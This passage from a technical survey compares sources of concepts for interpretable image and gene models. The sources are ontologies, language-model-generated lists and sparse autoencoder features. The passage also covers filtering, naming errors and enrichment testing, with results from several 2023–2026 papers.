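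Using WordNet's links to turn off child concepts in the ordinary model brought no measurable benefit. Only 101 of the 613 concepts for CIFAR-100 were in WordNet, because a language model had written them. Concepts selected from an ontology already have such links, so they wouldn't have this problem, although topical links could turn off the wrong concepts.

The model in *Concept Flow Models* (Wang and Paschke, 2026) classifies an image by following a tree of classes, where each branching point has its own concepts. To recognise a cat, it first separates animals from vehicles with concepts such as "fur texture", then uses "pointed ears" to rule out frogs, birds and deer, and finally distinguishes cats from dogs and horses. A flat model's explanation of the same image included "vehicle body paint" and "side doors".

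The table compares the tree with LaBo, a flat bottleneck model that had the same candidate concepts.

| Dataset | Concepts used per class, flat | Concepts used per class, tree | Accuracy, flat | Accuracy, tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 57.7 | 6.9 | 90.9 | 91.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 184.3 | 55.0 | 71.0 | 72.3 |
| UCF-101 (actions) | 190.6 | 45.8 | 84.6 | 84.6 |
| Birds | 357.9 | 109.3 | 65.1 | 65.7 |
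| Tiny ImageNet | 369.4 | 92.1 | 69.9 | 70.8 |

The tree used far fewer concepts with almost no change in accuracy, but the number fell below 32 only on CIFAR-10. Deeper trees would divide the concepts into smaller groups, but accuracy fell with depth when the total number of concepts stayed the same. The tree can also use incorrect concepts. For one picture of a belted kingfisher, it used "orange streaks" that weren't there. These results show that a hierarchy can reduce how much there is to read, but they don't show that it helps people understand better.

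### Filters and their cost

Filters should run after the search wherever possible. If a filter deletes "Sports by century" from the ontology beforehand, the search may no longer reach the useful categories below it. Each filter can also remove a concept that the model encodes, so coverage should be measured before and after each one, and the search should select replacements for the removed concepts.

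| Filter | Example of what it removes | Coverage it may cost |
|---|---|---|
| Names that organise pages, such as "by year", "images" or "logos" | "Dairy by country" | Differences in date or place that no other concept expresses |
| Information content below a lower limit | "World" | Texts that fit no narrower concept on the list |
| Information content above an upper limit | "Gaelic games by century" | Rare subjects, including serious ones such as food poisoning |
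| Cosine above 0.9 with a concept already chosen, the limit Wang and Paschke use | "Sports by year" beside "Sport by year" | Distinctions between concepts with similar vectors, possibly including opposites |
| Names that contain a class name | "Albums" when the task is to recognise albums | Little for explaining one task, more for general use |
| Concepts the model detects poorly on labelled examples | "Screen door" for bathrooms | Weak cues that the model combines |
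| Concepts that people describe in different ways | "Style" | Technical terms that specialists understand, if the testers are lay people |
| A limit of 8 to 16 concepts on the display | Everything ranked lower | None in the set itself, but readers miss lower-ranked concepts unless they can open the full list |

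## Choosing between an ontology, a language model and the model's own features

Filtering can remove bad concepts from a set, but it can't add concepts missing from the ontology. One alternative is to ask a language model for a list of concepts that suits the task. Another is to extract features from the model under study and then name them. Some researchers combine approaches by extracting the features first and then labelling them with concepts from an ontology.

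### Asking a language model

In *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) ask GPT-3 which features matter most for recognising each class, what people commonly see around it, and what its superclasses are. They run each prompt twice, combine the answers and apply five filters. The table follows one list for the ten classes of CIFAR-10.

| Filter removes concepts that | Concepts left | Examples of removed concepts |
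|---|---|---|
| (before filtering) | 177 | – |
| Are longer than 30 characters | 174 | "feline features (e.g., whiskers, ears)" |
| Have a similarity above 0.85 to a class name | 164 | "a car", "vehicle", "animal" |
| Have a similarity above 0.9 to another concept | 154 | "the ocean", a near-duplicate of "the sea" |
| Match the training pictures too weakly, according to CLIP | 147 | "legs", "passengers" |
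| The bottleneck can't learn to score accurately | 142 | "a wheel", "a house" |

The filters also remove reasonable concepts, such as "vehicle" and "animal", which are the kind of superclasses that the third question asks for. CIFAR-10 has thousands of pictures of horses, deer and dogs, so "legs" must have failed because CLIP matched it weakly. The filters hardly affect accuracy (86.26 per cent with them, 86.56 without), but they do affect the explanations. Without filters, the three concepts with the largest weights for "automobile" were "cars", "car" and "a car".

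The method is "label-free" because nobody marks which pictures show which concept. CLIP supplies that information instead. Let $p_i$ be the list of CLIP's similarities between concept $i$ and every training picture, and $q_i$ the list of scores that the bottleneck gives the same pictures. Training adjusts the bottleneck to maximise

$$\mathrm{sim}(p_i,q_i)=\frac{\bar{q}_i^{\,3}\cdot\bar{p}_i^{\,3}}{\|\bar{q}_i^{\,3}\|\,\|\bar{p}_i^{\,3}\|}$$

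where the bar means that the list has been rescaled to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the cube applies to each number separately. Cubing gives the strongest matches most of the influence. The scores inherit CLIP's mistakes, and Oikarinen and colleagues recommend other methods for medical datasets that already have concept labels.

They also tested how much the result depends on the particular list by asking GPT-3 for a new ImageNet list and repeating the procedure. The new set had 4,380 concepts, compared with 4,523 in the original, and its accuracy was 71.89 per cent, compared with an average of 71.95 per cent for the original. That gap is about as large as the variation between training runs on the same list. But the explanations of the same image differed. In the two published examples, some concepts, such as "wipes" and "toiletries", appeared in both versions with different contributions,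 and others appeared in only one.

Two auditors who each generated a list could therefore give different reasons for the same decision, and accuracy wouldn't show whose reasons were better. Saving the list makes the model reproducible, but the list still depends partly on chance.

Oikarinen and colleagues also compared concept lists from GPT-3 with lists of the class names' neighbours in ConceptNet. On four datasets, accuracy was 0.1 to 1.5 points higher with GPT-3's lists. On birds, it was 74.31 per cent with GPT-3 and 2.19 per cent with ConceptNet. ConceptNet works best with common single words, so they split longer class names and looked up each part, such as "great", "white" and "shark" for "great white shark". This fails for a bird like the groove-billed ani. Large sets of random words do far better than 2.19 per cent, so the lookup probably left very few concepts after filtering. The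 result is a good reason not to use a graph that lacks the class names, but it is weak evidence about an ontology that contains them.

### Starting from the model's own features

De Santis and colleagues object to any list fixed in advance, whether people, a knowledge graph or a language model supplied it. The model may be unable to learn the concepts from the available data, and the concepts may not help to predict the answer. For photographs of skin lesions, language models suggested "warm to the touch", which no photograph can show, and "medical report", which doesn't appear in the data. Features that a model has already learned should avoid both problems. Their Mechanistic Concept Bottleneck Model has four steps:

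1. Train a sparse autoencoder on the vectors that an image model computes for its training pictures, and discard features that are almost never active.
2. Show GPT-4.1 ten pictures that strongly activate a feature, with the relevant region highlighted, and ten that don't activate it. Ask for a short name that isn't a class name, then merge features whose names are nearly identical.
3. Have GPT-4.1 mark whether the named concept is present in up to 1,000 pictures.
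4. Train a new layer to predict these marks from the original model's vectors, and a classifier to predict the class from the concept scores.

To compare models fairly, they hold explanation length constant. A concept's contribution to a class is the absolute value of its score times its weight. The Number of Contributing Concepts (NCC) is the average number of concepts needed to reach 95 per cent of the total contribution. For example, if five concepts contribute 6, 3, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the top three reach 96 per cent, so the count is 3. The table gives accuracy in per cent at an NCC of 5.

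| Model | Source of concepts | Birds | Skin lesions | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | 76.67 | 79.37 | 76.15 |
| Mechanistic | The model's own features | 73.70 | 72.75 | 72.18 |
| VLG-CBM, modified | Language model | 69.12 | 64.55 | – |
| Label-Free | Language model | 58.08 | 61.44 | 62.20 |
| Discover-then-Name | CLIP's features | 48.12 | 43.92 | 60.23 |

The Mechanistic model's lead is largest when explanations are short. On birds, its lead over VLG-CBM falls from 4.6 points to 1.9 when averaged over NCC values from 5 to 30, and its lead over the Label-Free model falls from 15.6 points to 3.1.

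These results don't isolate the effect of the concepts' source. GPT-4.1 labelled the images for the Mechanistic model, while VLG-CBM used Grounding DINO, the object detector that did badly on abstract shapes. Discover-then-Name also works only with CLIP, so it started from a different image model. A cleaner test would use the same image model throughout and have GPT-4.1 label the images for every concept set, including one selected from an ontology, which this comparison lacks.

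De Santis and colleagues also replaced the concept names with random ones such as "bird pizza" before the annotation step. On birds, the real names gave higher accuracy at an NCC of 3 to 5, though the random names still did much better than guessing. At an NCC of 10 or more, the random names did about as well as the real ones.

The original VLG-CBM failed this test completely. With random names, it nearly matched the unrestricted model's accuracy using only one or two concepts per prediction. It looks for each concept only in pictures of the classes the concept belongs to, so learning "bird pizza" is almost the same as learning the class. The table therefore uses a modified version that looks for every concept in all the pictures.

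### Naming errors

Naming features afterwards introduces its own mistakes. Some features of the skin-lesion model got names about skin tone, probably because highlighting the skin around a mole changed the skin's appearance and GPT-4.1 over-interpreted the change. The annotation step is also unreliable. GPT-4.1 agreed with human labels of bird attributes 69.5 per cent of the time when it saw 25 pictures at once and 74.0 per cent when it saw one at a time. The human labels are noisy, which limits the agreement any annotator could reach. However, most attributes are absent from most birds, so an annotator that always answered "absent" might do at least as well on random pictures.

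Steps 3 and 4 reduce the harm from a wrong name by training the new concept score to match the name, but the score then no longer measures the original feature. If GPT-4.1 names a dark-border feature "skin tone", the new layer learns skin tone, and there is no longer any reason to expect the concept to be easy to learn or useful for the task. The finished model may be easier to understand, but it is weaker evidence about how the original model worked.

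In *Discover-then-Name* (2024), Rao, Mahajan and colleagues use the autoencoder's features directly as the bottleneck and name each feature after the closest of 20,000 common English words in CLIP's representation space. Two features for different kinds of bridge both got the name "bridges". When the researchers added "arch bridge" and "suspension bridge" to the vocabulary, the features got those names. When they removed the word for bridge, the names became "prague" and "lisbon", cities with a well-known arch bridge and suspension bridge respectively.

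A fixed vocabulary therefore limits the names even when the features are good. An ontology could help, since software could start at "bridge" and test whether a subclass fits better. In the user study, names more similar to the feature tended to be more accurate, so requiring a minimum similarity would help avoid giving a feature a name when none matches well.

### Labelling features from an ontology

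Biology is a good test of labelling features from an ontology because it already has large databases of named processes and the genes involved in them. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (Kendiukhov, 2026) applied the approach to Geneformer, a model trained on gene activity in about 30 million single cells. Sparse autoencoders on its 18 layers produced 82,525 features, of which 43,241 (52.4 per cent) matched an entry in at least one of five databases, including the Gene Ontology.

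The matching uses enrichment testing, which asks whether a feature's most important genes include more members of an entry than chance would explain. Kendiukhov took the 20 genes on which each feature was most active. If the background contains $N$ genes, of which $K$ belong to the entry, the probability that $n$ random genes include at least $k$ of them is

$$P(X\ge k)=\sum_{i=k}^{\min(n,K)}\frac{\binom{K}{i}\binom{N-K}{n-i}}{\binom{N}{n}}$$

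This is the one-sided form of Fisher's exact test. Suppose there are 10,000 genes and 100 of them take part in DNA replication. A random set of 20 genes would include 0.2 of these on average. If a feature's top 20 genes include five, the probability of at least that many by chance is about 1 in 800,000. For at least three, it is about 1 in 1,000.

Three genes would be convincing if DNA replication were the only entry tested, but with 5,000 entries, chance alone would produce about five results that extreme. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure corrects for this by sorting the $m$ probabilities from smallest to largest, finding the last rank $r$ at which the probability is at most $0.05\,r/m$, and accepting every entry up to that rank. This keeps the expected share of false matches among the accepted ones below 5 per cent. If only one entry out of 5,000 is accepted, its probability must be 0.00001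 or less, so three genes are too few but five are enough.

If the background gene set includes thousands of genes that are inactive in the cells under study, processes common to all cells will look enriched for almost any feature. A good control is to draw random sets of 20 active genes and count how many of the sets match an entry.

Even a sound match doesn't settle what to call a feature. The 43,241 features had 336,067 matches, or nearly eight each, so someone still has to choose between them. Many of the matches are convincing, such as the one for a cell division feature whose top genes include CDK1 and CDC20. Another feature matched "B cell activation", although the cells came from K562, a leukaemia cell line that doesn't consist of B cells. The label describes a list of genes, many of which also have other roles.

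Kendiukhov tested 50 well-matched features by setting each to zero. For the median feature, Geneformer's output changed 2.36 times as much for genes in the matched entry as for other genes. Part of this difference probably comes from the matching itself, because a feature matches an entry when it is most active on some of that entry's genes. A stricter test would compare the entry's genes with genes outside it that activate the feature equally.

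Another test used cells in which researchers had suppressed a single gene. It included 48 transcription factors, which switch other genes on or off. Suppressing them changed features linked to the genes they are known to control in only three cases. The features seem to represent which genes are active together much better than which genes control which.

### What an unmatched feature may mean

Nearly half of Geneformer's features matched no database entry. An unmatched feature may be noise, a mixture of several concepts, or a real process that no database contains yet. It may also correspond to an existing entry that has too few genes among the feature's top 20 to pass the test.

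Kendiukhov found that 95 to 98.5 per cent of unmatched features belong to groups of features that are often active together and include matched ones. This is weak evidence that the unmatched features are meaningful. Each layer has only 6 to 12 such groups, which cover 96 to 99.5 per cent of all features, so almost any unmatched feature would belong to one, as Kendiukhov acknowledges.

The databases may also describe the wrong kind of concept. For scGPT, a similar model, only 32.4 per cent of the features in one layer matched the five databases, but 99 per cent were significantly more active in at least one type of cell. With so much data, even a small difference can be statistically significant, so many of these links may be weak. Still, a list of cell types could probably label some features that a list of processes can't.

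Claye, Marschall and colleagues (2025) warn in *Discovering Interpretable Biological Concepts in Single-Cell RNA-seq Foundation Models* that enrichment restricts labels to existing knowledge. To choose genes for a feature, they take a cell that activates it, find the most similar cells that don't, copy over one gene's activity at a time, and measure how much the feature changes. This favours genes that affect the feature over genes that merely accompany it. They tested the ranked genes against the Gene Ontology and asked an immunologist to interpret a sample of features. The immunologist recognised some as cell types, such as muscle cells. Nearly half the features got no interpretation from either source.

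An unmatched feature is useful because it shows where the ontology may be incomplete, which an ontology search alone can't reveal. Parisini and colleagues turn this idea into a test for an existing concept set. They look for a feature $j$ that conflicts with the relation between two known concepts:

$$\mathrm{sign}(Z_{12})\neq\mathrm{sign}(S_{1j}\,S_{2j})$$

Here $Z_{12}$ is the similarity between the two concepts, and $S_{1j}$ and $S_{2j}$ are their similarities to the feature. In the flat-Earth example, $Z_{12}$ is negative for the distances to the two poles, but the product on the right is positive when $j$ is depth, the missing concept. In simulations, the test distinguished a round Earth from a flat one only when the similarities gave more weight to directions that affect the model's answer, not when they were ordinary cosines.

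### Do models organise concepts as ontologies do?

*Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (2026) calls the output of a sparse autoencoder a "flat dictionary", a list of labelled features with little information about how they relate. If models arranged concepts as ontologies do, researchers could take these relations from an ontology.

*Unveiling Ontological Commitment in Multi-Modal Foundation Models* (Keser, Schwalbe and colleagues, 2024) extracts a hierarchy from CLIP. The method computes a vector for each class name, repeatedly merges the closest vectors into groups, and names each group after the closest concept in an ontology. On the CIFAR-10 classes, the paper's measure of agreement with human judgement was 92 per cent for a large version of CLIP and 46 per cent for a smaller one. The large version also had a better prompt ("a photo of a cat" instead of "cat"),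 so size may not explain the whole gap.

This kind of clustering always produces a tree, even if the groups have nothing to do with biology. Keser and colleagues give the example of a model that groups frogs, cats, dogs and horses by the usual background of their photographs. Naming such a group after the closest ontology entry could hide this reliance on background, because the name may still sound sensible.

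Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, study the features of image models. They treat feature $p$ as a parent of feature $c$ if $p$ is usually active when $c$ is, that is, if

$$P(p\text{ active}\mid c\text{ active})$$

is high. Of the six kinds of autoencoder they tested on CLIP, one produced no hierarchy and four produced mostly two levels. Only one produced a substantially deeper hierarchy. One of the shallow ones has a hierarchy built into its design, but its child features were often no more specific than their parents.

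Some groups looked like part of an ontology, with chickens below birds, and roosters and hens below chickens. But the bird group also contained angels, probably because of their wings. Another group, "pool", contained both swimming pools and billiard tables, which no sound subclass hierarchy would put together. Grandien and colleagues attribute this to CLIP's training on captions, where the two share a word.

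A further difficulty is absorption, in which a specific feature takes over from a general one. For example, the "tennis" feature may switch off when the "tennis racket" feature is active. Grandien and colleagues also found a softer form, in which the general feature stays active but weakens as the specific one gets stronger. Absorption can mislead anyone who labels features from examples. If "tennis" is inactive whenever a racket is visible, its strongest examples may all show empty courts, and "tennis court" will look like the right label.

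A related question is whether a language model's knowledge of a concept's class is separate from its other knowledge about that concept. Zhang, Meroño-Peñuela and Simperl (2026), in *Can LLMs Faithfully Solve Ontology Engineering Tasks?*, tested this on two Qwen3 models with classes from Wikidata, WordNet and schema.org. They copied part of the model's internal state for one subject into its computation for another. If they copy the right part from Australia to Amsterdam, the model should complete "Amsterdam is an instance of" with "country" instead of "city", but still place Amsterdam in the Netherlands. The score is the average of the success rates for changing the class and for preserving everything else. An intervention that does nothing scores 50 per cent, because it preserves everything.

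The interventions could change the class, but they also disturbed other facts. The best methods, which learned directions spread across the whole representation, did better than sparse autoencoder features. So these models represent class membership in a form that affects their answers, but not as a cleanly separate variable.

These studies support using an ontology's hierarchy to organise a list of concepts for readers, but they don't show that the model follows the same links.

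### Comparing the sources

Cost and repeatability matter as well as quality. Naming and annotating a feature in the Mechanistic model cost about $0.16, so the 2,648 concepts for ImageNet came to roughly $420. Annotating ImageNet one picture at a time would have cost about $9,250. The autoencoder also needed some human supervision and different settings for each dataset.

Claye and colleagues point out that autoencoders trained on different data or with different random starting values can find different features. The published results for the Mechanistic model average three runs that share the same annotations, so the small variation of 0.1 to 0.2 points at an NCC of 5 doesn't measure this instability. An ontology search gives the same list every time if its settings and the model stay the same.

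| Source | Coverage | Faithfulness | Readability | Cost | Repeatability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ontology search | Limited to the ontology's entries, weak for sentiment in Wikipedia | Needs testing | Stable names, some of them odd | Mostly preparation | High if all settings are on record |
| Language model | Good for familiar classes, may omit specialist concepts | Needs testing | Usually natural phrases | Low for the list itself | Low unless one saves the list |
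| Own features, named by a language model | Can include concepts nobody expected | Features come from the model, names may be wrong | Varies with the features | Highest | Features and names can both change |
| Own features, labelled from an ontology | Keeps unmatched features visible | Features come from the model, matches may be wrong | Technical but well defined | Training the autoencoder, then cheap matching | Labels repeat, features may not |

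The best choice depends on what the explanation is for:

| Situation | Source to try first | Precaution |
|---|---|---|
| A profession already has a vocabulary for the question, as in grading arthritis | The experts' list, extended from a medical terminology | Check that the model can detect each concept |
| Several models need the same explanation vocabulary | An ontology, with a fixed-depth set | Record the release and cleaning rules |
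| A team needs a bottleneck for everyday objects quickly | A language model | Save the list and compare it with random names |
| An analyst wants to find out why one model behaves unexpectedly | The model's own features | Look at the examples before reading the names |
| The subject has a detailed ontology, as in gene research | The model's own features, labelled from the ontology | Report the unmatched share and test random gene sets |
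| An existing concept set may have gaps | The existing set, compared with the model's own features | Test a suspected concept on new data before adding it |
| People will correct the concept scores | A short expert list or retrained features with human-checked annotations | Test whether corrections have the intended effect |
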